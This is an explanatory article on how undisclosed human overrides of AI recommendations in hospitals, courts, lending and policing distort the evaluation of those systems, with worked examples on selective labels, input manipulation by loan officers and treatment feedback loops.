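# Undisclosed human overrides and the evaluation of AI recommendations

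## From recommendation to outcome: the steps and the people involved

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A program on a hospital ward warns that a patient may be about to collapse, and a doctor decides whether to go to the bedside. A risk score supports bail, and a judge sets the terms of release. Later, someone uses the outcome to evaluate the advice. That evaluation can be badly wrong if the person departed from the advice and the evaluators never find out. Such a decision is an undisclosed human override. Statisticians, doctors, legal scholars and forecasting researchers have all worked on parts of the problem, often under different names.

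Suppose a hospital installs a tool that warns of impending cardiac arrest, and after a year the management reports that arrests on the wards have fallen by a quarter. A chart review then finds that doctors did nothing about roughly half of the warnings. The fall in arrests is compatible with at least three explanations. The doctors may have heeded the good warnings and ignored the bad ones, in which case they deserve much of the credit. The warnings may all have been sound, in which case the hospital lost half of the benefit. Or the tool may have had no effect, and arrests fell because the hospital had hired more night nurses.

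In August 2025 the BBC and the Guardian reported that patients in British general practice who were examined with an AI stethoscope were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. The statistician Thomas Lumley recounts the story in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The full trial, published later by Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) as *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 practices to receive the stethoscope or carry on as before. Across all registered patients, practices with the device detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no sign of a benefit. After twelve months, 70% of the practices that had received the stethoscope used it rarely or had stopped, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope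 study published in The Lancet*.

The August figure came from comparing patients whom a clinician had examined with the device against similar-looking patients elsewhere. The trial team concluded in Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* that the technology worked and that too few doctors used it consistently. That may be right, but as Lumley points out, randomisation no longer supports the claim when the comparison is between people who got the examination and people who did not. The claim then depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups.

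### The chain and its notation

Each case passes through four steps: inputs, recommendation, human decision, outcome. Five letters are enough to describe them.

- X is the information the system receives.
- U is what only the person knows or notices.
- R is the recommendation.
- D is the decision the person makes.
- Y is the outcome.

The system computes R from X alone, so R = f(X). The person can also draw on U and R, so D = g(X, U, R). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, uses almost the same scheme. Its examples of U are a defendant's expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. It also adds a noise term for factors such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour, which can sway a judge but carry little or no information about what the defendant will do.

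For example, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 35,627 admissions to the general wards of Inha University Hospital in South Korea during 2023. X was four routine vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. The software used these to compute a risk score between 0 and 100. A score of 95 or more triggered an alert, R, which suggested that staff review the patient but did not require it. D was whether staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours, and the main Y was cardiac arrest on the ward. U would include anything a nurse could see at the bedside that the four vital signs don't capture.

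Human choices already shape the recommendation. If a hospital moves the alert threshold, the same patient with the same score can get a different R. This step is longer in American courts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes the Public Safety Assessment, which turns nine facts about the arrestee's age and criminal history into three risk scores. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, such as the jurisdiction's resources, to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. A badly chosen formula can therefore turn reasonable scores into a poor recommendation.

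The person can also influence X. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language-model tool called AI Consult that reads what the clinician has typed into the patient's record and returns a green, yellow or red response. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, found that the share of visits with an initial red response fell from 45% to 35% over their study. They took this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors in advance. If so, part of the tool's effect came before it made any recommendation in a given case, and counting heeded and ignored alerts would miss that part.

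The outcome Y depends on the decision D. Y(1) is the outcome if the person acts, and Y(0) is the outcome if the person does not. Only one of the two occurs in a given case, and the other is the counterfactual outcome. Statisticians speak of selective labels when outcomes are known only for cases decided one way, such as those of defendants whom a judge released. Ben-Michael and colleagues also assume that the recommendation R affects Y only through D. In their experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrestees did not know whether the judge had received a recommendation. If a judge had mentioned it and the arrestee had behaved differently as a result, the recommendation would have affected the outcome apart from its effect on the decision.

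A *recommendation* is the action, score, forecast or draft that the system gave in a particular case, in the form the person saw. An *override* is any final decision that differs from the recommendation because a person changed, replaced or disregarded it. An *undisclosed override* is one that those who later judge the system cannot see, whether somebody hid it or nobody wrote it down. *Adherence* is a final decision that matches the recommendation, whatever the person's reason. The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that people overrode. These terms do not cover a stethoscope that stays in the drawer, because it produces no recommendation to follow or override, but leaving it unused weakens the overall result in much the same way.

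Adherence in this sense does not mean that the advice changed anything. At Inha, staff acted on the alert in 1,409 of the 2,906 admissions that had one (48.4%). When the alert appeared, 52% of the patients in those 1,409 admissions had already set off a conventional vital-sign trigger in the hospital's older warning systems, compared with 40% of the patients for whom staff took no action. Some of the staff who acted on the AI alert would presumably have gone to the bedside without it.

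Unlike the invented hospital, Inha recorded what staff did, so Park and colleagues could report cardiac arrests in 1.06% of the admissions where staff acted and 2.07% of those where they did not. Without that record, an outsider would have had only the overall figure of 46 arrests in 2,906 admissions. But even a complete record can't show what would have happened in the 1,497 admissions without a response if staff had acted. The two groups were defined by how staff responded, not by random assignment. Many patients in the group without a response had come in while the rapid response team was off duty and the hospital was short of staff, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may have confounded the result. (Some of them work for VUNO, the company that makes the software.) Better logging can prevent a missing record, but an evaluator still needs an experiment or an assumption to learn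 what the other decision would have led to.

### Three questions about one system

People who ask whether an AI tool "works" may have any of three questions in mind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate them as follows.

- Predictive validity: how close do the system's predictions come to the actual outcome Y?
- AI-versus-Human: does the system predict better than a person working alone?
- AI-plus-Human: what happens to decisions when a person receives the system's recommendation, compared with a person who does not?

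Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, as an example shows. Suppose doctors must make a yes-or-no diagnosis in 1,000 cases, and the correct diagnosis later becomes known in every case. The system is right in 850 cases, and doctors working alone are right in 800. The two agree in 750 cases (700 where both are right and 50 where both are wrong) and disagree in 250, of which the system gets 150 right and the doctors 100. So the system predicts fairly well and is right more often than the doctors. Suppose the doctors now see its recommendations and can decide as they like in the 250 disagreements.

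| What doctors do when they disagree with the system | Overrides | Correct recommendations | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep their own answer | 250 | 850 | 800 |
| Give way only where the system is right | 100 | 850 | 950 |
| Give way only where the system is wrong | 150 | 850 | 700 |

The same system can leave the doctors' performance unchanged, make it much better, or make it worse. We can't predict which from the system's accuracy or its lead over the doctors. We can't predict it from the override rate either, since the worst result in the table comes with a middling rate.

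When overrides are undisclosed, an evaluator who sees only the final decisions and assumes they match the recommendations will put the system's accuracy at 80%, 95% or 70%, depending on the row of the table. The actual accuracy is 85% in every row, so undisclosed overrides can make the system look better or worse than it is.

Real studies also find different answers to whether advice was good, whether clinicians followed it and whether patients did better. Penda's tool was later tested in a randomised trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients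 whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The trial cannot establish that clinicians were to blame for wasting good advice. Treatment failure was rare, and the confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever anyone did, as one of the researchers notes in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

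Deciding whether to keep the person in the loop also requires comparing the person and system together with the system alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) argues that a joint workflow is worth keeping only if its average result beats both the person alone and the system alone. In the six clinical settings it reanalysed, clinicians did better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone. A study that only compared clinicians with and without the model would have counted all six as successes. In a coding benchmark the paper examined, the joint workflow beat both alternatives. The paper also points out that an organisation running the joint workflow observes neither alternative, so it has to pay for someone or the system to redo the task alone to find out how each would perform.

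The Inha study cannot answer the AI-plus-Human question, because every ward had the alerts, leaving no comparison group without them. Cardiac arrest was far more common after an alert than in admissions without one (1.58% against 0.07%), which suggests that the score identifies patients at risk. But a simple tally could understate the score's predictive validity, because it would count each arrest that staff prevented after an alert as a false alarm.

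### Who cannot see the override

Among those with an interest in the system, the doctor who overrides a recommendation may be the only one who knows about it. Developers are often far from the decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a radiologist who overrides particular outputs and also reports the pattern to others who can act on it, such as the developer. If the radiologist only overrides the outputs, the developer has no reason to think anything is wrong.

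Managers may not know when their own staff disregard an AI's advice. When Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult, its quality team drew 100 cases at random and compared the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice itself, and the final notes. They found many cases where the clinician had not followed correct and usable advice. A manager who saw only the final notes would not have known this.

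Outside evaluators often lack this kind of material. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, reviewed 50 studies and found that 64% reported only technical measures and no data on clinical workflow. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found workflow or process measures in 13 of 275 records. Some of the research teams behind the reviewed work may have had the data without publishing it, but readers still don't have access to it.

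A court hearing a claim years later may have the signed order and evidence of the injury but no record of what the software advised. The person affected usually knows the least. Patients in the Kenyan trial never saw the tool's interface, so they could not have known that a red alert had appeared or that the clinician had dismissed it.

An override can go undisclosed without anyone deliberately concealing it. A records system may store the final prescription and discard the AI's suggestion. Clinicians may also acknowledge an alert just to dismiss it. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* describes this habit and other workarounds. If the log records the acknowledgment but not what the clinician did next, an override can be indistinguishable from adherence.

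### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about overrides comes from three fields. In medicine, software warns clinicians about drug interactions, doses and possible diagnoses. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains that the warning may be a score on a dashboard, a ranked list of patients or a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

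American courts use risk scores such as the Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS, a commercial product. The scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest, and judges may depart from them when deciding on bail or a sentence.

In business forecasting, a statistical model might predict that a shop will sell 600 units of a product next month, and a planner who knows about a coming promotion might raise the number to 650. The 600 is the system forecast, the 650 is the final forecast, and the change is an adjustment, or partial override. The company learns its actual sales whichever number it issued, so anyone who kept both forecasts can score both, as long as the forecast did not itself affect sales (for instance, by leaving the shop short of stock).

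## The forms an override takes and the traces they leave

An override can be a doctor clicking "reject" and typing a reason, or a judge deciding against a recommendation without noticing it on the form. These leave very different records. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in the United States, most of whom help produce risk scores for bail hearings or use them. Pretrial officers described shaping both the information that went into a score and the recommendation that came out, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. Riley calls all of this overriding, and separates whether a record exists from who witnesses the act. For example, a judge may watch an officer argue against a recommendation that the database still lists as unchallenged.

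### Rejection, with and without a reason

Open rejection leaves the fullest trace. A Virginia pretrial officer who disagrees with the state's risk tool enters a different recommendation in the case management system and justifies it to the court in a short paragraph. An evaluator can then see the tool's recommendation, the officer's recommendation, and the officer's reason for departing from the tool.

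Officers often make these rejections for reasons other than doubt about the tool's prediction. One officer told Riley about homeless defendants who used heroin every day and might die if released. Another recommended against bond for people charged with child sex offences because of how their release would look, while acknowledging that many had no criminal record. Neither officer was disputing the predicted chance of rearrest, so later arrest data can't show whether they were right.

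The number of formal overrides can also be misleading. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. They can avoid the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without entering an override. Officers at an agency that reports a 14% override rate may therefore disagree with the tool far more often.

When a person rejects a recommendation without giving a reason, the record contains at most a mismatch between advice and action. Some cardiac arrest alerts at Inha may have gone unanswered because a nurse judged the patient stable, and others because nobody was free to check. An evaluator who treats every unanswered alert as a clinical judgement will overstate how often staff thought the alert was wrong, and one who treats them all as neglect will understate it. A typed reason helps only if the person took some care over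 it.

### Edits saved over the original

Suppose a planner raises a system forecast from 600 to 650 units by typing the new number over the old one in the same field, and the shop then sells 640. The recorded forecast is off by 10, although the model's forecast was off by 40. If the shop sells 605 instead, the recorded forecast is off by 45 and the model's was off by 5. An evaluator who doesn't know about the edit will credit the model with the planner's good adjustments and blame it for the bad ones.

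Written drafts raise the same problem, and the change can't be measured by simple subtraction. Axon, a supplier of police technology, sells a program called Draft One that drafts police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill in the gaps and sign a statement that the report has been reviewed. The digital rights group EFF (2025) examined user manuals, police emails and software settings, and found that the draft disappears once the officer has pasted the text into the report and closed the window. The audit log shows that the officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but it doesn't contain the draft.

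EFF campaigns against police use of the product, but Axon agrees with it on this point. An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company did not store the original draft "by design", to spare its customers "more disclosure headaches". A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version, but the comparison is weak because a word processor does not write the first version.

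EFF gives the example of a report in which a suspect "made a threatening gesture". Draft One processes speech, not video, so the phrase could describe something the officer saw or something the software inferred from the conversation. If the phrase is wrong, nobody reading the report later can tell whose mistake it was.

Section 13663 of the California Penal Code, in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report, so anyone with access to both can compare them. The requirement covers only the first draft, so an officer who generates several could leave the later ones out of the record.

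### Recommendations nobody reads

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument produced a recommendation in every eligible case, but almost no judge seems to have used it. The state legislature ordered a sentencing risk tool in 2010, and the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission spent most of the following decade developing one. The tool adds up points for factors such as age, gender and previous convictions to estimate whether a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. Judges don't see the score. If it is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", a recommendation that the judge order a pre-sentence investigation report on the defendant's background. Otherwise the form shows "NA". The Commission hoped the reports would help judges find people suited to alternative sentences.

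Courts began using the form in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges from five counties and eight other officials, who were probation officers and current or former Commission staff. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting the decision to order a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

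Some of the judges who ignored the tool were enthusiastic about other risk assessments, so distrust of algorithms doesn't explain their behaviour well. Pruss offers three organisational explanations. The first is county custom. Some judges ordered a report in every trial case, others only in serious cases, and others almost never, and none wanted to change. In many counties the reports told judges little they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.

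The second explanation is the tool's history. Years of opposition from the public and from within the courts had led the Commission to remove the tool's most controversial parts, including the display of risk scores, and many judges found what remained useless. The third explanation is poor communication with judges. The pandemic disrupted the Commission's training campaign, but judicial training also had deeper problems. One judge, for example, was attending an online class in the background during an interview with Pruss.

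The court file would not show most of this. A judge who orders a report in every trial case appears to follow every "Additional Information" label, and a judge who never orders one appears to reject them all, even if neither judge has read the labels. An evaluator who calculated adherence from these files would mostly be measuring local habit.

In 2019, before the tool launched, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited its accuracy and fairness. They also projected that counties would become more alike in how often they ordered reports, assuming that judges would follow the tool every time. After the launch, the Commission's own analysis found no corresponding change in the ordering of reports and no impact on sentencing.

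The interviews suggest that the risk scores never had a chance to influence anything, so their quality remains an open question, though someone who saw only the Commission's result might conclude that they were poor. Fifteen judges is a small sample, and only 17% of those Pruss approached agreed to talk. But Pruss expects that the volunteers knew and cared more about risk tools than their colleagues did, so judges in general probably used this one even less.

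This has also happened outside Pennsylvania. The sociologist Angèle Christin studied four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, and found that many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk tools available to them, as Stanford News reported in *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017).

### Changing the inputs until the answer changes

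Some systems give the user no way to reject a recommendation. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a major European bank whose software rated each loan applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically refused anyone below a minimum standard. Loan officers could not overrule a refusal, but they could change the applicant's details and ask for a new rating. Their bonuses depended on the volume and terms of the loans they made, not on whether customers repaid.

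In one application from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000, and the officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000. The software returned a rating of 12, but the bank required 11 or better. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. Finally, the officer put the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

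The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt. Berg and colleagues could study the others because one rarely used risk management system had stored them all, generally without the loan officers' knowledge. It held 442,255 attempts for 242,011 applications. Applications that first fell just below the minimum standard went through many more attempts. In 2009 and 2010, applications that first received an 11 averaged 1.93 attempts, and those that first received a 12 averaged 2.76.

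Some of these officers were surely correcting honest mistakes. To test whether they were doing anything else, Berg and colleagues compared loans with the same final rating. If officers had only been fixing errors, the number of attempts should not have predicted default. While the minimum rating was 14, 12.15% of loans that just met it after more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.09% of those that took one or two. The difference was significant only at the minimum rating, where changing an entry could turn a refusal into a loan. Cuts to recorded debts and costs also predicted default. Officers could make those cuts by leaving something out, whereas adding income required paperwork.

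In the official record, each of these loans looks like perfect adherence because the software rated the customer as acceptable and the bank lent the money. An evaluator would conclude that the software underestimates risk near the minimum rating, although part of the error comes from what officers typed in. The later journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), found the practice widespread among loan officers and estimated that their incentives had reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

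Pretrial officers can do something similar. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between recommending release and recommending against it, the officer would take the entries for employment and drug history and "play with it and change it to see where it falls". This changed the recommendation in only a few cases. An odd entry may also reflect an officer's definition of a term rather than manipulation. In the same agency, one officer told Riley that employment required 20 hours of work a week, and another said at least 30.

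People may also spoil data without trying to get a particular answer. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) describes staff in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court who dragged their feet and obscured data. It attributes this to resentment of closer surveillance by managers and fear of losing professional skill. Riley cites earlier research in which police officers interfered with patrol car antennae so that managers could not listen to them. This fieldwork shows that the practices exist but not how often they occur, so an evaluator cannot use it to correct a system's score. Poor performance on such data may be due to the model or to the data.

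### Changing the rule for every case

On 1 January 2009 the same bank tightened its cutoff rating from 14 to 11 because its managers were worried about the economy. An applicant rated 13 could get a loan in December but not in January, although the software's estimate of the risk was the same. The managers had overruled the system's old answer for everyone rated 12, 13 or 14, but a case-by-case search for overrides would find nothing because no loan officer had departed from the system's answer.

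An evaluator who doesn't know when the rule changed could easily misread the outcomes as steady performance. Among loans that had taken one or two attempts, 2.16% defaulted within a year under the old rule and 2.28% under the new one. The default rate should have fallen if nothing else had changed, because the bank had stopped lending to its three riskiest groups of accepted customers. The financial crisis is an obvious possible reason it didn't fall, but the effects of the economy and the ratings can't be separated using these two figures alone.

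The new rule, which the bank applied openly to all cases, also encouraged officers to make hidden changes to individual applications. The bank left officers' sales targets unchanged, and applications that first received a 12 went through 0.83 more attempts on average than before the rule.

There is often no neutral threshold to return to. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain of criminal risk scores, a lower threshold for "high risk" flags more people who would not reoffend, and a higher one misses more who would. Choosing between those errors is a value judgement. An evaluator who does not know who set the threshold, and when, may credit or blame the model for a choice managers made.

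### Agreement and deference

When a final decision matches the recommendation, the person may have reached the same answer independently or accepted the system's answer without much thought, and the record can look identical either way. One pretrial officer told Riley that nobody should override a properly administered risk assessment, because the tool gives the best result. That officer's cases would show perfect agreement regardless of how good the recommendations were.

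Evaluators often treat expert agreement as evidence that a system is accurate, but the strength of that evidence depends on how independently the expert reached the answer. Suppose a system and a doctor each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree in 68%. When they agree, they will be right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). Suppose instead that the doctor accepts whatever the system proposes. They will agree in every case but be right in only 80%, so their agreement provides no evidence beyond the recommendation itself.

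A signature doesn't show whether an officer reviewed the AI's draft. A police officer who signs an unedited Draft One report may have checked every sentence or read none of them. Axon told one Colorado police department that a bug had, at least three times, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting a draft unread.

Lending provides evidence that people's judgment can change a great deal while their decisions look the same on record. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines an experiment in which a bank paid some of its loan officers by the volume they lent. Those officers gave more weight to the recorded facts about applicants and overlooked unfavourable information that was not in the records. The loans they approved had the same observable characteristics as before, but the default rate rose by 24%, and the default model that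 the researchers attributed to the bank lost its predictive power. These officers were not simply accepting an AI system's advice. Still, an evaluator who had only the recorded facts and the defaults could have blamed the model for the effects of officers looking less carefully at information outside it.

To separate agreement from deference, an evaluator needs the person's first judgement, recorded before the recommendation appears. If a doctor first wrote "no", saw a recommendation of "yes" and then decided "yes", the recommendation probably changed the decision. Even then, the record won't show whether the doctor was convinced or merely gave in.

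### What three kinds of log reveal

The table compares a log that stores only final decisions, a log of what users clicked, and a full decision log. The full log is assumed to also keep the rule in force, the person's first judgement and every version of the inputs.

| What the person does | Log of final decisions | Log of clicks | Full decision log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the recommendation and gives a reason | Only the decision | The rejection | The recommendation, the rejection and the stated reason |
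| Rejects it without a reason | Only the decision | A dismissal, or nothing if the person just acts differently | The mismatch, but not the motive |
| Adjusts it and saves over the original | Only the adjusted version | That an edit took place | Both versions and the difference between them |
| Never opens it | Only the decision | No opening, if the user has to click to see it | The unread recommendation, if the log also records viewing |
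| Changes the inputs until the answer changes | Only the last decision | Repeated attempts | Each set of inputs and each answer, but not which inputs were true |
| Changes the threshold or rule for all cases | At most an unexplained shift in decisions | Nothing unusual in any single case | The score, the rule in force and the date of the change |
| Agrees with it | Only the decision | An acceptance, and perhaps how quickly it came | Whether the person's first judgement already matched |

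## Why outcomes alone do not show who was right

A clinic uses a system that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The clinic has kept only the doctors' final answers, and later scans of every patient show that 90% of those answers were correct. It also knows that doctors overrode the system in 10% of cases, but not in which ones. The system's own accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

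A log of which answers the doctors changed would solve this clinic's problem, because the question is yes-or-no and anyone with the log could work out what the system recommended. In many other settings, even a perfect log would not show who was right, because the decision changed the outcome or prevented anyone from observing it.

### Working back from final accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the recommendation was correct, and *F* the share in which the final decision was correct. An override on a yes-or-no question either turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Call the share of all cases with a helpful override *c* (for corrected) and the share with a harmful override *h*. Then

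F = a + c − h

The override rate *o* is c + h. Replacing c with o − h and rearranging gives

a = F − o + 2h

In the clinic, F is 90% and o is 10%. The system was right 80% of the time if every override helped (h = 0) and 100% of the time if every override hurt (h = 10%). The formula has a factor of 2 because each override that hurts instead of helping gives the system one more correct answer and the doctor one fewer, which shifts the gap between them by two cases.

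An evaluator can sometimes learn more from the override rate than this example suggests. Harmful overrides produce wrong final decisions, so h can't exceed the share of final decisions that were wrong. If the doctors had overridden 30% of recommendations and 90% of final decisions had been correct, at most 10 of those 30 percentage points could have been harmful. The system's accuracy would then be between 60% and 80%, so the doctors must have improved on it.

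If the clinic doesn't know the override rate, a final accuracy of 90% is compatible with any system accuracy from 0% to 100%. Even a system that was always wrong would lead to that result if doctors corrected 90% of its answers. A reliable upper limit on overrides narrows the range. If doctors changed no more than 2% of answers, the system's accuracy is between 88% and 92%.

If more than two diagnoses are possible, a doctor can also replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Such an override adds to o without changing either accuracy, so the evaluator has one more unknown.

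A clinic that stored every recommendation and learns the right answers independently can count how often the system was correct, without this algebra. Independence is hard to achieve, though. A senior doctor who has seen the system's answer may lean towards it when deciding what the right answer was, and some test results exist only for patients whom somebody chose to test.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

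Suppose a tool recommends release for 70 defendants. The judge releases 50 and detains the other 20, and 5 of the 50 reoffend. A release recommendation is an error if the defendant would reoffend when released. If none of the 20 detained defendants would have reoffended, the tool was wrong in 5 of 70 cases (7%). If all of them would have, it was wrong in 25 of 70 (36%). The range would be just as wide even if the court had logged every recommendation, decision and reason.

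Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. The problem is easy to miss in a database that records "no new offence" for everyone without a new arrest, including people who were in jail and had little opportunity to offend.

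Outcomes are missing mostly for one kind of disagreement between the human and the AI. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a microlending company. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment data showed whether the borrower defaulted. There was no repayment data for loans that the officer had refused but the system would have approved. An evaluator could therefore check whether the system was too strict but not whether it was too lenient.

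D'Amour also gives the size of the uncertainty in comparing the AI alone with the human decision-makers. It equals the share of cases that the AI would accept and the person refused, multiplied by 1 + ℓ, where ℓ is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of lending to a bad one. If the two costs are equal, the multiplier is 2 because each disputed applicant is a mistake for one side and a success for the other, which is also why the accuracy formula contains 2h. If the 70 defendants came from a group of 100, the judge's 20 detentions would leave the difference between the tool's and the judge's error rates uncertain by 40 percentage points.

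An evaluator could assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, but as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, this ignores anything the judge knew that was not in the database. In the example, 10% of the released defendants reoffended, so the evaluator would assign 2 new offences to the 20 in jail and put the tool's error rate at 10%. If the judge detained people who had threatened a witness in court, perhaps half of them would have reoffended, and the error rate would be 21%. If the judge was reacting to a surly manner that predicts nothing, 10% may be about right. The results of Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of Virginia's sentencing tool depend on this kind of assumption.

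*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out when an evaluator can replace the range with a single figure. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, release must be unrelated to how they would behave if released. Statisticians call this "missing at random", and a judge who makes good use of private information violates it. Every kind of defendant must also have some chance of release, a condition called "overlap". According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), people arrested in New Hampshire for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for pretrial release. If courts there never release such defendants, even a large number of past cases can't show how they would behave if released.

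Evaluators who can't defend these assumptions can report the range, or pay to observe more outcomes and narrow it. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates how much each additional observed outcome would reduce uncertainty about the risk of very bad outcomes. Ranking cases by that reduction per unit of cost shows where to spend a limited budget. A lender could follow such a ranking by granting some loans it would normally refuse. A court can hardly release people it considers dangerous to collect data, but random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges sometimes supplies some of the missing data.

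### Alarms that prevent what they predict

Hospitals usually learn what happened to every patient, but treatment may have changed the outcome. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, and the warning is counted as a false alarm. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears. Statisticians call such treatments confounding medical interventions.

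Overrides strongly affect this illusion. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, a model raises an alarm for 100. Without treatment, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the other 900. Treatment prevents two out of three deteriorations, and for simplicity, staff choose at random which alarms to act on. Precision is the share of alarms followed by deterioration, and sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients who had an alarm.

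| Alarms that staff act on | Alarms followed by deterioration | Apparent precision | Apparent sensitivity | All patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60% | 75% | 80 |
| Half | 40 | 40% | 67% | 60 |
| All | 20 | 20% | 50% | 40 |

The model is the same in every row, but it looks best when staff ignore its alarms and worst when they act on them and save the most patients. A hospital that doesn't know how often staff acted on the alarms can't tell whether the model has become less accurate or staff have started acting on its alarms more often.

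Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the same effect. When the model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, apparent sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40% and apparent precision by about 65%, though the model had not changed. They warn that a hospital might respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

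The negative predictive value (the share of patients without an alarm who don't deteriorate) is a common measure that doesn't have this problem. It remains 98% in every row of the table, because 880 of the 900 patients without an alarm stay well. Ansari and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the model influences staff only through its alarms. That condition would fail if nurses checked less often on patients without an alarm.

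Ansari and colleagues recover the other measures by estimating how many bad outcomes the model's use averted and adding them back. In the last row of the table, treatment has cut deterioration from 8% of all patients to 4%. That reduction occurred entirely among the 10% of patients with an alarm, so it equals 40 percentage points within that group. Adding 40 points to the apparent precision of 20% gives the true precision of 60%.

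The figure of four points is hard to obtain in real life because it requires estimating what the treatment does and how the model changed doctors' use of it. If doctors treat sicker patients more often for reasons not recorded in the data, the estimate will be wrong, and no test on the same data can rule this out. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, whereas many hospital systems update their scores every hour.

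Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. They argue that if clinicians follow it closely, apparently poor performance could be a sign of success. It could also be a sign that staff are following a poor model. Suppose a second model raises alarms for 100 patients, only 20 of whom would deteriorate, and treatment does nothing for them. With full adherence, its precision is also 20%. An evaluator with a record of adherence can see the problem, but needs to know the treatment's effect to tell the two models apart.

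### Monitoring only untreated patients

Judging the model only on untreated patients, to avoid the effect of treatment on outcomes, can give the right precision but the wrong sensitivity. On the ward where staff acted on half of the alarms at random, they left 50 alarms alone, and 30 of those patients deteriorated, which gives the correct precision of 60%. Altogether, 50 untreated patients deteriorated, and the model had raised an alarm for 30 of them, so sensitivity appears to be 60% when it is really 75%. The estimate is too low because treatment removed half of the patients with alarms from the sample and none of the others.

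Staff don't choose which patients to treat at random, either. If they are good at spotting who is ill, they might treat 45 of the 60 patients who would deteriorate, along with 5 who would not. Only 15 of the remaining 50 alarms would then precede a deterioration, so the staff's skill would lower the model's apparent precision to 30%.

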